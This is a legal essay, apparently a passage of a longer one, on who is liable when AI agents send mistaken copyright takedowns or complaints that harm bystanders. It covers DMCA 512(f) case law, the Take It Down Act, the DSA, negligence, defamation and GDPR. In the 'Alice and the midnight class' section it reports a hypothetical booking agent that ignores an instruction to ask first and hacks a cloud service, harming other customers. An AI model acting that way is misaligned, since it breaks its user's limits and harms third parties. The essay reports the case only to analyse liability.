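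The lamp seller usually cannot sue the marketplace instead, because section 512(g) protects good-faith removal. Search engines get this protection with fewer conditions, because the duties to notify the user and honour a counter-notice apply only to material that a service stores for its subscribers. Google can therefore delist a page in good faith without notifying anyone or becoming liable to the page's owner.

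Courts have also limited the alternatives to suing for damages under section 512(f). The law professor Eric Goldman reports in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* that a federal court in Oregon ruled in September 2026 that the section displaced a state-law claim for interference with business. Earlier courts had ruled similarly. If courts treat negligence claims the same way, the lamp seller could not sue over a careless copyright notice, although she might be able to sue over a careless fraud report. In the same month, a Texas court held that section 512(f) provides only for damages, so a court cannot use it to order someone to stop sending notices.

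### An honest mistake is enough

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set the main standard in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* in 2004. Rossi's website advertised "Full Length Downloadable Movies" but had none. An employee of the film studios' association believed the advertising and complained to Rossi's internet provider. The court held that a copyright owner is not liable for an unknowing mistake, even an unreasonable one.

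The association had used a program called Ranger to find suspicious sites, but three or four employees reviewed them and made the decisions. In a later case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2012) argued that *Rossi* had therefore distinguished automated systems. The passage it quoted describes who made the decision but contains no ruling on a sender that leaves the decision to software.

The Ninth Circuit added a duty in *Lenz v. Universal*. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video on YouTube of her children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant at Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, decided that the song was the focus of the video and included the video in a notice with more than 200 others. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use. YouTube removed the video in June and restored it about six weeks later, after Lenz sent two counter-notices.

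In its final opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that senders must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, because fair use is lawful. The sender's conclusion only has to be honest, and the court said it could not dispute an honest conclusion even if it would have reached the opposite one. A sender that claims to have considered fair use but did not can still be liable. The court also allowed nominal damages, a token sum for people like Lenz who have lost no money.

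The first version of the opinion, from September 2015, had discussed software. Tushnet (2015), in *Carry on dancing*, quotes the passage. It suggested that a program might do enough to consider fair use if it flagged only videos that met three conditions:

- the pictures matched those of a copyrighted work
- the sound matched the same work
- nearly the whole video came from that one work.

People could then review whatever remained, which would have included Lenz's video because she had shot the footage herself. Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, replied that there was no evidence that programs could assess fair use, and that a sender relying only on a program would need one that could apply the legal factors.

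The court dropped the passage on algorithms in March 2016. WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) lists the other deletions, including a statement that considering fair use "need not be searching or intensive". The final opinion neither approves nor forbids notices that only a program has checked. Language models make Judge Smith's objection harder to apply, because a model can write a paragraph on each fair-use factor for any page it finds, and an honest-belief standard does not require those paragraphs to be good.

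### A million notices to one website

The best-known dispute over fully automated notices began when film studios sued Hotfile, a file-hosting site, for infringement. Warner Bros. alone had sent Hotfile about a million notices since early 2009, according to a declaration by Kaplan (2014) supporting Warner. Hotfile counterclaimed under section 512(f) because some of those notices had led to the removal of files that Warner did not own.

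According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Warner admitted knowing that its system produced false positives. Warner argued in its defence that it could never know in advance which notices would be wrong. Hotfile argued that Warner did not have enough basis for a good-faith belief about the files in dispute, and questioned whether general confidence in an automated system was sufficient.

In September 2013 the judge refused to rule for Warner without a trial, because the evidence suggested that Warner had "intentionally targeted files it knew it had no right to remove". An employee who deliberately chose the wrong files would have created the same liability, so the ruling is weaker authority against automation than it first appears. But the judge also remarked that an unreliable review process could leave a sender "vulnerable to suit". The parties settled before a jury could rule on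 Warner's defence.

### A short video about fair use

A case from August 2026 shows how little consideration can satisfy a court. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted excerpts from recordings of city council meetings made by Waltham Community Access Corporation (WCAC), the local public-access station. In September 2023 WCAC sent YouTube three notices about 15 of these clips. YouTube disabled the group's whole channel days before a local election and restored it in late November.

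WCAC's news director, Christopher Wangler, had read an email about fair use from a member of Channel 781 and watched a YouTube video on the subject. Wangler concluded that some of the group's videos might be fair use but that excerpts without editing or commentary were not, and WCAC complained only about such excerpts. Wangler paid little or no attention to other relevant points, such as how short the clips were, that the recordings were factual, and whether the clips harmed any market for the recordings.

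The judge followed *Rossi* and *Lenz* and ruled for WCAC without a trial. Wangler had researched fair use, tried to apply it and reached a conclusion before sending the notices, so no reasonable jury could find that WCAC lacked an honest belief. Wangler's analysis "may have been deficient", but section 512(f) did not require a reasonable one. Channel 781 also argued that WCAC wanted to suppress criticism of city officials. The judge treated this motive as irrelevant once WCAC had considered fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents Channel 781, says it will appeal to the First Circuit.

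Channel 781 had asked the court to require a belief that was both honest and reasonable. In its brief (Channel 781 News, 2025), it pointed out that courts often read "good faith" to include reasonableness, for example in bankruptcy law and in the law on disclosing private communications. It argued that *Rossi* had relied on cases about differently worded statutes, and that the website owner in *Rossi* had caused the mistake. It also argued that Congress wanted protection against unjustified removals, and that a purely subjective standard can hardly provide it.

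The argument about purpose is stronger than the one about wording. Even if a good-faith belief has to be reasonable, section 512(f) still requires a *knowing* misrepresentation, and someone who sincerely holds a foolish belief does not normally know it is foolish. Channel 781's more modest fallback argument was that a sender must at least apply the relevant facts it already has, but the judge's ruling gives that requirement little effect.

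WCAC's notices were not automated, and Channel 781 accused it of abuse, not mistaken identity. But an operator could easily copy the steps that protected WCAC by having its agent consider fair use, exclude some pages and save its reasons. The operator could then argue that it had done more than Wangler did. It is unsettled whether a court would count the agent's reasoning as the operator's own.

Few people win claims under section 512(f), although the Eleventh Circuit has upheld one plaintiff's victory at trial. Losing can also be expensive. In one case on Goldman's list of past cases, the court ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side $91,000.

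### Checking less and knowing less

Suppose the lamp shop's agent sends 10,000 complaints and 2% name the wrong seller. The shop can be almost certain that it is accusing about 200 innocent people without knowing that any particular complaint is false. Warner's defence in *Hotfile* rested on this difference.

Suppose two shops use the same faulty agent, which is wrong 60% of the time. One shop inspects 100 complaints, finds about 60 errors and keeps sending complaints, while the other never checks. Their victims suffer equally, but the first shop has created evidence its victims can use to show that it believed its complaints were probably false. Inspecting doesn't create this risk for a shop that then fixes the agent, so the law does not punish checking itself, but it gives the second shop no reason to start.

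The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this advantage. Under the test that the Ninth Circuit applied in *Lenz*, a sender counts as knowing a fact if it believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The shop that found 60 errors would meet the test if it then stopped opening the pages to avoid knowing. The shop that never looked would not, because it never suspected errors. Lenz could not show wilful blindness for the same reason, because she had no evidence that Universal thought her video was probably fair use. An operator that knew its error rate was 2% would not meet the test either, since any single complaint would still be 98% likely to be right.

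Objections from bystanders can give the shop reason to suspect that its agent's complaints are wrong. If 40 sellers have told the shop that its agent confuses trading names, and the shop responds by letting the agent handle the objections itself, the shop can no longer say that it had no reason to doubt the next complaint. An objection that fails to help the bystander who made it may therefore still help someone the agent accuses later.

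Some courts have applied the doctrine of wilful blindness more broadly than the Ninth Circuit did. In 2024 a federal court in Illinois accepted that "ostrich-like business practices" could lead to liability. Goldman describes an October 2025 Florida ruling against a bookseller who had sworn in a counter-notice that a removed listing was lawful. The bookseller had relied only on what suppliers said, which the court called wilful blindness. An operator that relies only on its agent's output is in a similar position, though the book's publisher had disputed the bookseller's listing.

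The statute requires a belief from the complaining party, which is the shop, so a notice that nobody read is not necessarily false just because a program holds no beliefs. People believe many things they have not seen because they trust an instrument. A shop can likewise honestly believe each match if its software is right 99 times in 100, but not if it knows the software is usually wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation went further in *Hotfile* and argued that an automated process known to make errors could never be enough. That would rule out even very accurate software, since all software makes some errors.

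The harder case is a shop that does not know how accurate its agent is. The court in *Lenz* treated a sender's claim to a good-faith belief it had never formed as a misrepresentation. On that reading the shop could be liable, because it knows it formed no view of the seller's listings. The Department of Justice argued in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2017) that this part of *Lenz* was wrong. It told the Supreme Court that section 512(f) covers only a false statement that the material is infringing, made by a sender who knows the statement is false or is wilfully blind to that. On that view the shop would owe nothing, because it did not know its complaint about Northlight Lamp Co. was false. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the disagreement unresolved.

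Judge Smith's dissent offered a way to stop senders from benefiting from their ignorance. Under old fraud law, people who know that they have no basis for a statement can be liable as if they knew it was false. The shop knows that nobody looked at the listings, and that would satisfy the knowledge requirement unless it had good grounds to trust the agent. The Department replied that fraud law covers recklessness, whereas Congress chose the word "knowingly". Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress wrote "reasonable grounds to know" when it wanted a lower standard. This is a good argument about what Congress enacted, but Congress wrote the section in 1998, before senders could file a million notices without reading them.

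Unlike older matching software, an AI agent may write in its working notes that the trading name differs slightly from the copier's and then file the complaint anyway. If an employee had written that note, a court might well attribute the doubt to the employer. None of these cases decides whether an operator knows what its agent wrote in a log that nobody opened. If courts decide that it does, operators will have a reason to read their logs, but also to avoid keeping them.

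### What *Cox* changed for platforms

The sender's legal position would matter less if platforms checked complaints before acting, but Section 512(g) gives them little financial reason to, since they would owe a wrongly accused user nothing. Suppose a check costs $2.50 in staff time and 5% of complaints are wrong. A platform would spend $50 for each wrongful removal it prevented, so it would pay for the checks only if keeping that user happy were worth more than $50.

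Ignoring complaints, by contrast, used to be legally risky for internet providers. In 2019, Sony and other music companies won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, a provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices of infringement. An appeals court later threw out the damages, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the remaining theory of liability because knowing about users' infringement is not enough to make a provider liable.

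This reduces the pressure to obey every notice, but probably less for a marketplace than for an access provider. A marketplace stores the photographs and may earn a commission when the seller who copied them sells a lamp. Courts can hold a business responsible for infringement that it profits from and has the right and ability to control, and *Cox* left that separate rule in place. Platforms also depend on film studios and record labels for licences, and many operate in Europe, where other rules apply.

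*Cox* may help bystanders more after a removal than before it. A host that restores material early risks losing its safe harbor, but the safe harbor is now worth less to a host with little other exposure to liability. Such a host could restore material that was obviously wrongly removed in a day or two, at less risk than before. But it has no duty to do so, and the $50 calculation is the same as before.

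### The 48-hour rule and suspended senders

In 2025 Congress put platforms under much more time pressure with the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue platforms that don't comply. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, but it has no counterpart to section 512(f) and no counter-notice process.

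The European Union's Digital Services Act is slower and puts more responsibility on the sender. After a warning, an online platform must suspend anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, for a reasonable time. In deciding whether to suspend a sender, the platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the sender submitted, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the sender intended.

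| | US copyright law | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | "Timely" decision |
| Sender's statement of good faith | The use is unauthorised | The image is non-consensual | The notice is accurate and complete |
| Consequence for a mistaken sender | Damages, if the misrepresentation was knowing | None in the Act | Suspension, if manifestly unfounded notices are frequent |
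| Accused user's way to object | Counter-notice | None in the Act | Free internal complaint |

The short deadline is well justified, because an intimate image can spread widely in hours and restoring the victim's privacy afterwards is nearly impossible. But an agent that searches for a client's face may instead find pictures that a lookalike performer published of herself for a living. The platform has two days to decide. It isn't liable if it wrongly removes the pictures, but it answers to a regulator if it wrongly leaves them up. It will usually remove them, and the performer has no statutory way to have them restored.

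The European suspension rule suits automated mistakes much better than section 512(f) does, because a platform can act on the sender's record without proving what anyone knew. The rule would clearly cover an agent that keeps reporting blank pages, but the lamp complaint is less clear. Under the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can tell that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis, and someone has to compare the photographs to see that the shop's pictures are missing. The rule also exempts most small platforms, does not cover search engines and does not compensate the bystander.

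Under American copyright law, hosts need a policy against repeat infringers, but not one against senders who repeatedly accuse the wrong people. Google expelled Topple Track from its trusted program voluntarily.

### Why rights holders want to keep the honest-belief standard

Many copyright owners are individuals without lawyers. A photographer who finds her picture on a stranger's site has to judge whether the use is fair, which experienced judges disagree about. If she had to pay damages and legal fees whenever a court later found her view unreasonable, she might not complain at all. The Department of Justice gave this as a reason Congress could sensibly have protected sincere senders, including individual artists.

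Section 512(f) applies the same standard to counter-notices, so a user who sincerely but unreasonably claims fair use is as safe from liability as the sender of the notice. The Department warned that a stricter rule could deter people like Lenz from asking for their videos back. That risk is serious because so few people contest wrongful removals already.

Large companies have a further reason to oppose a reasonableness standard. Kaplan's declaration attributes widespread use of automated systems to the volume of infringement on file-sharing sites. A studio that sends a million notices with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes, and under a reasonableness standard it might have to defend its methods in court over any of them.

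These reasons are much more convincing for disputed legal judgments than for mistakes about who or what is on a page. Fair use is hard to judge, but it isn't hard to check whether a page is blank or whether a listing belongs to the named seller. Congress could keep the honest-belief standard for fair use and require reasonable care in identifying the target. The photographer would still be protected, but the lamp shop would have to explain why no person or program compared the account on the form with the one on the page.

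## Who owes a bystander a duty of care?

Section 512(f) covers only copyright notices under American law. If the lamp shop's agent had reported Northlight Lamp Co. for selling counterfeits, or had complained to a marketplace in London, the seller would have to rely on general law, most often negligence. She would need to show that the agent's act counts as the shop's and that the shop owed her a duty of care.

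### Whose act it is

An AI agent is not an agent under the law of agency, because software cannot agree to act for anyone. It also has no money to pay damages. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper by a working group of lawyers convened by a Singapore government agency, takes it as settled that AI agents are not legal persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, likewise classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court would therefore normally treat the agent's complaint as if the shop's owner had typed it.

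The best-known AI case on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. But it based the duty of care on Moffatt's relationship with the airline as a customer. The case therefore helps a bystander argue that an AI agent's actions count as the company's, but not that the company owed the bystander a duty of care.

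Treating an agent as a tool also makes it harder for bystanders to get compensation. If a clerk makes a careless mistake at work, the employer has to pay for it, even if the employer trained and supervised the clerk well. This vicarious liability requires the clerk to have committed a wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its final statement of July 2026 that an AI system cannot commit one, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). If the lamp shop replaces its clerk with an agent that makes the same mistake, the seller has to prove that the shop itself was careless. If an employee carelessly approved the agent's draft, vicarious liability would apply again. A shop whose staff read every complaint is therefore more exposed to vicarious liability claims than one whose staff read none, although it will probably make fewer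 mistakes.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's text, printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets the defendant offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. That makes it more modest than the "simple but powerful guardrail" that Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, describes in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The lamp shop could no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable owner would have expected the mix-up, or that the marketplace should have looked at the photographs. AB 316 does not create a duty of care, so it helps only claimants who are already owed one.

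Courts have begun to apply similar reasoning to statements that no person wrote. The Munich case concerned two publishers falsely linked to scams. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that on 28 May 2026 the court held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The court considered each summary a self-contained statement and rejected the argument that users could check the links, according to Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal.

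In July a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over Google's earlier chatbot, Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Neither court treated the software as a separate wrongdoer.

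Delaware officials announced a plan in July to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, which may complicate the question of who owes a bystander a duty of care. If the plan took effect, a bystander could sue the firm itself, but could collect no more from it than its assets are worth.

### Why lost income gets less protection than injury

If a pharmacy's AI agent sends the wrong medicine to a stranger, who takes it and falls ill, a court will readily find a duty of care. Common-law courts have generally required people to avoid foreseeable physical injury to others since *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman fell ill after apparently finding a snail in her ginger beer. She could sue the manufacturer even though a friend had bought the drink.

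Pure economic loss is different, as the 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* illustrates. A contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The court awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. It refused the £1,767 that the factory would have earned from four more melts during the power cut. The same carelessness caused all of these losses, but the last did not follow from damage to property. A wrong complaint reduces the lamp seller's sales without damaging her stock, so her loss resembles the £1,767.

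Courts mainly fear liability without a limit. One cut cable can stop thousands of businesses from earning. In 1931, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Businesses also take income from each other all the time through lawful competition, and many can protect themselves by contract.

These reasons apply poorly to a misdirected complaint. The agent has to enter one account on the complaint, so only one seller is affected, and most of her losses stop when the marketplace restores her listings. She also had no chance to make a contract with a shop she had never heard of.

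English courts allow claims for economic loss when there is a special relationship between the parties, usually because the defendant took responsibility for something on which the claimant depended. The closest precedent for the lamp seller is the House of Lords' 1994 decision in *Spring v. Guardian Assurance*. Spring, an insurance salesman, could not find work because his former company had carelessly written a reference that made him look dishonest. The Lords allowed him to sue in negligence, even though the company had sent the reference to someone else and his loss was purely financial. The lamp seller has likewise lost income because of careless words to a third party. But Spring had worked for the company, and the judges relied on that relationship.

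One judge dissented in *Spring* because defamation law already protects people who honestly pass on information to someone with a proper interest in it, and that protection would be much weaker if they could be sued for carelessness instead. The same objection applies to complaints but, as with takedown notices, it is a weak excuse for a shop that did not compare two account numbers.

American law also imposes no general duty to avoid causing economic loss by accident, but states differ on the exceptions. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they lost when residents moved away. It said the main exception covers people whom a transaction was meant to benefit. This exception does not fit the lamp seller, because the complaint was directed against her rather than meant to benefit her.

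New Jersey law is more favorable to bystanders. In *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak from a railway tank car forced an airline to leave its terminal for about 12 hours. The state's highest court let the airline sue for lost business because it belonged to an identifiable group that the defendants had reason to know they could harm. A seller named in the complaint is easier to identify than anyone near a railway line, so she would have a better chance in New Jersey.

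### What the UK taskforce concluded

Because few AI liability cases have reached English courts, the taskforce's 130-page statement, though not binding, is the fullest guide to how they might decide one. Its general conclusion is that negligence can apply to AI without new principles, so the existing limit on economic loss remains. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, under the January draft nobody could be liable in negligence for economic harm without a "special relationship". Mishcon de Reya describes the taskforce's position as largely unchanged in the final version.

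Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the taskforce expects most negligence claims about AI to concern professionals or statements made by AI. Both kinds of claim usually come from someone who relied on advice or information. The lamp seller had not relied on anything herself, but was harmed because the marketplace relied on the complaint.

The statement treats developers differently depending on how specialised their product is. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made potentially harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. A company that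 sells an agent specifically for filing complaints is closer to the maker of the radiology tool, although a wrong complaint does not cause physical injury as a missed tumour does.

A developer that issues updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. This could discourage developers from fixing faults, but A&O Shearman points out that leaving a known fault unfixed also exposes them to claims.

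The passage most favourable to bystanders concerns autonomy. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does on its own, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) places this point in the statement's treatment of causation, where it answers a defendant who argues that the machine's independence broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. The claimant must still establish a duty of care, even when the mistake is as foreseeable as the confusion of two similar trading names in the lamp seller's case.

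The final statement also covers harm with several causes. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the example of two plants that carelessly release equal amounts of waste into a river, together pushing pollution over a threshold. The law may hold a polluter responsible for materially contributing to the damage even if its own waste was not enough to cause it. Similarly, suppose a marketplace suspends any seller who receives three complaints in a week, and agents working for four different shops all wrongly accuse the same seller. Each shop could argue that its complaint made no difference, because the other three were enough to get her suspended. The material-contribution approach would overcome that argument, provided that the shops owed her a duty.

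Missing records don't necessarily defeat a claim either. A&O Shearman reports that a court may draw conclusions against a defendant who created the uncertainty by failing to keep information. Operators in England therefore have a reason to keep their agents' logs, even though a log could show that the agent had noticed the mismatch.

The statement leaves out intellectual property, data protection, the economic torts (such as deliberately interfering with someone's business) and the use of AI by public authorities. It therefore does not address copyright complaints as such, or a tax office that stops a family's benefits because of a faulty match.

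### Alice and the midnight class

The Singapore working group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case. Alice asks a personal assistant agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document on a cloud service, but the service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The hack causes the provider more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

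Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything high-impact. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that hacking qualified, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group agreed that each company involved could foresee harm from carelessness, but doubted that the companies were close enough to the victims to owe them a duty. A duty to these strangers could amount to a duty to everyone in the world. The case for a duty is that developers intend people to use their products at scale, and customers expect them to keep fixing faults. Some members also argued that a company with more control over what an agent does should have its potential victims in mind.

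Even if the victims were owed a duty of care, they might not be able to show that anyone had been careless. The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user. She had given a sensible instruction, and watching the agent constantly would defeat its purpose. The company that built the assistant could have tested whether it obeyed such instructions, and the model's developer could have trained the model not to break the law. But the group accepted that the hack might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

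The group also disagreed about foreseeability. Hacking a server is an extreme way to book a class, so a court could find the resulting loss too remote. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly. The law generally asks whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. This test helps the lamp seller more than Alice's victims, because lost sales are the obvious result of a complaint that names the wrong shop. The seller's difficulty is showing a close enough relationship with the defendant, although the agent did single her out.

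### Colorado's vanished duty

A legislature can create a duty of care where courts have not. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it repealed the requirement in May 2026, before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, critics had argued that the obligations would stifle innovation.

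The replacement for the Colorado AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will let people ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request human review when an automated system materially influences a decision against them about a job, loan, insurance or public benefits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the reviewer must look at the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the computer. HMRC's temporary staff would have needed better evidence than the travel match to meet that standard.

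Few bystanders harmed by AI agents' errors would benefit from the law. It excludes certain fraud-prevention uses, which could exempt some of the systems most likely to make false accusations. A marketplace's decision to suspend a lamp seller is not clearly a covered decision either. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) confirms that individuals gain no new right to sue. The repealed duty would not have helped the lamp seller much, because the agent confused her name with another and did not discriminate against her.

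### Defamation

A defamation claim requires no duty of care, and it can compensate a business for sales lost because of a false statement. The claimant has to show that the defendant communicated something false and damaging about them to someone else. In English law, it is no defence that the defendant meant another person. In *Newstead v. London Express Newspaper* (1940), a newspaper accurately reported that a Harold Newstead of Camberwell had committed bigamy. An innocent man of the same name, also from Camberwell, sued and won, though the jury awarded him only a farthing.

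Claimants have to prove more under American law. A private person generally has to prove that the publisher was at least careless, and a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The first major American ruling on a chatbot was in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked, found that this was false and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless.

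Those reasons would hardly help the lamp shop. A complaint form carries no warning that its contents may be invented, and the marketplace believed this complaint and acted on it. The seller can also point to specific lost sales, which Walters could not.

*Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) discusses Walters alongside several newer cases, including one brought by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor. Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Its founder, Justin Nielsen, said it was almost impossible to win back customers who saw such a warning, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the company's economic losses as a major strength of the case. In January 2026 a judge found that Google had asked too late to move the case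 to federal court. No court has yet decided whether Google is liable.

An operator is easier to hold responsible if it keeps repeating an error after being told about it. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murder, and that similar claims continued until at least September 2026, long after he told Google they were wrong. The description fits the suspected serial killer Keene informed on, so this looks like another case of mistaken identity. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of his case proceed. His allegations are unproven, but a lamp seller who had written to the shop before its second complaint could make the same argument.

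Who counts as the publisher of an agent's complaint is less certain. Under the UK taskforce's approach, a publisher is anyone who participated in or authorised the publication. A business that deliberately uses AI to publish statements is likely to qualify, and so is someone who reviews a statement before it goes out. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that even the developer of the underlying model could qualify if it had enough practical ability to stop further publication.

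An operator who doesn't read the complaint may be worse off here. Burges Salmon reports the taskforce's view that several common defences are unavailable for statements that AI wrote entirely and no person reviewed. Section 512(f) has almost the opposite effect, because a sender who reads nothing can more easily deny knowing that a notice was false.

Automation at the marketplace could defeat the seller's defamation claim, because defamation normally requires that a person receive the statement. If the marketplace's software read the form, removed the listings and suspended the account without any employee seeing the accusation, she may be unable to show that anybody thought less of her. She would have lost the same sales, but not because of damage to her reputation.

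### Data protection

European data protection law does not require a bystander to prove a duty of care or show that a human read the inaccurate data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. A person who suffers financial loss or distress from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that the organisation must then prove it was not at fault, which helps a bystander who cannot inspect the agent.

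The shop decided to process the seller's details for its complaint, and the details it linked to the accusation were wrong. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The rules protect only people, so the seller could rely on them if she trades as an individual but probably not if Northlight Lamp Co. is a limited company. Courts have not yet settled how the rules apply to an agent's mistaken complaint.

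The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied this rule to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found the review little more than symbolic. A marketplace that suspends sellers automatically, or has an employee approve whatever the software suggests, could face the same objection.

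The United States has no general equivalent. Its credit reporting law requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, which allowed Sergio Ramirez to sue TransUnion, but the law does not cover a lamp shop's complaint to a marketplace.

### Malicious prosecution and protection for reports

To win a claim for malicious prosecution, someone whom an agent wrongly reports to the police must show that the defendant was behind a prosecution, had no reasonable cause for it and acted maliciously, and that the case ended in the claimant's favour. In most of the mistakes described here, nobody brings charges, so the claim would fail. The House of Lords also refused in 2000 to extend the claim to internal disciplinary proceedings, so it would be unlikely to cover suspension by a marketplace.

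Malice is a further problem when nobody at the operator had heard of the accused. Singapore's top court considered a similar question about knowledge in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, and because the programmer knew of no mistake, the trades stood. IMDA doubts that this approach transfers easily to AI agents, whose choices a programmer may never have contemplated. If a court applied it to an accusing agent, it would look for malice in someone who wrote the software months before the agent singled out the accused.

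The law protects people who report suspected wrongdoing because many would stay silent if an honest mistake could ruin them. Defamation law gives a privilege to statements made to someone with a proper interest in receiving them, such as a complaint to a marketplace or a warning to an employer. In England, people lose the privilege if they act maliciously, which includes not caring whether the statement was true. California used to protect even deliberately false reports to the police from most civil claims, but since 2021 it has excluded reports that were knowingly false or made recklessly.

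These rules assume that a person formed a belief. An operator that never reads its agent's reports might argue, as it might under section 512(f), that it honestly trusted the software. That argument is convincing only if the software has a good record.

Banks have already faced this question in Britain, where the law protects those who report suspected money laundering in good faith. In *Shah v. HSBC*, a customer sought more than $300 million after HSBC delayed his transfers and reported them. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the bank might have to prove at trial that it had suspected him. Two years later, HSBC proved this with evidence about its staff and won. If a bank's AI agent filed reports without any staff involvement, the bank would have to explain who had suspected the customer.

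American law fits automated reports more easily because it protects a financial institution that reports a possible offence, and some courts do not require the institution to show good faith.

Whistleblower laws are a poor fit for accusations made by AI agents. The European Union's directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true, mainly from retaliation by their employers. An AI agent has no job to lose, so it does not need that protection. Its operator might need protection from lawsuits, but can reduce that risk by having someone read the accusation before the agent sends it.

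The case for legally protecting some automated reports is still strong. A company that detects child abuse images cannot have a person investigate every case fully, and without legal protection it might search for less. But the report's value to the police is what justifies this protection, and that reason does not apply to a shop that saves money by complaining about lamps without checking whose they are.

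### The lamp seller's claims

Suppose the seller trades in England as an individual, and loses £4,000 in profit during a three-week suspension. Her prospects would be roughly as follows:

| Claim | Shop | Developers | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably fails | Probably fails | Adds little to her contract |
| Defamation | Could succeed | Possible for the agent service, unlikely for the model company | Probably fails |
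| Data protection | Could succeed | Depends on their role | Could succeed |
| Malicious prosecution | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The shop was plainly careless, because its agent had the offending page and nobody checked that the account on it matched the one on the form. The marketplace's decision to act would not break the chain of causation, since it did exactly what the shop asked in the complaint. The bystander's negligence claim fails because the shop had no special relationship with her. A court could extend *Spring* to cover a person named in the complaint, and the usual fear of unlimited liability would not prevent it, but that would change the law.

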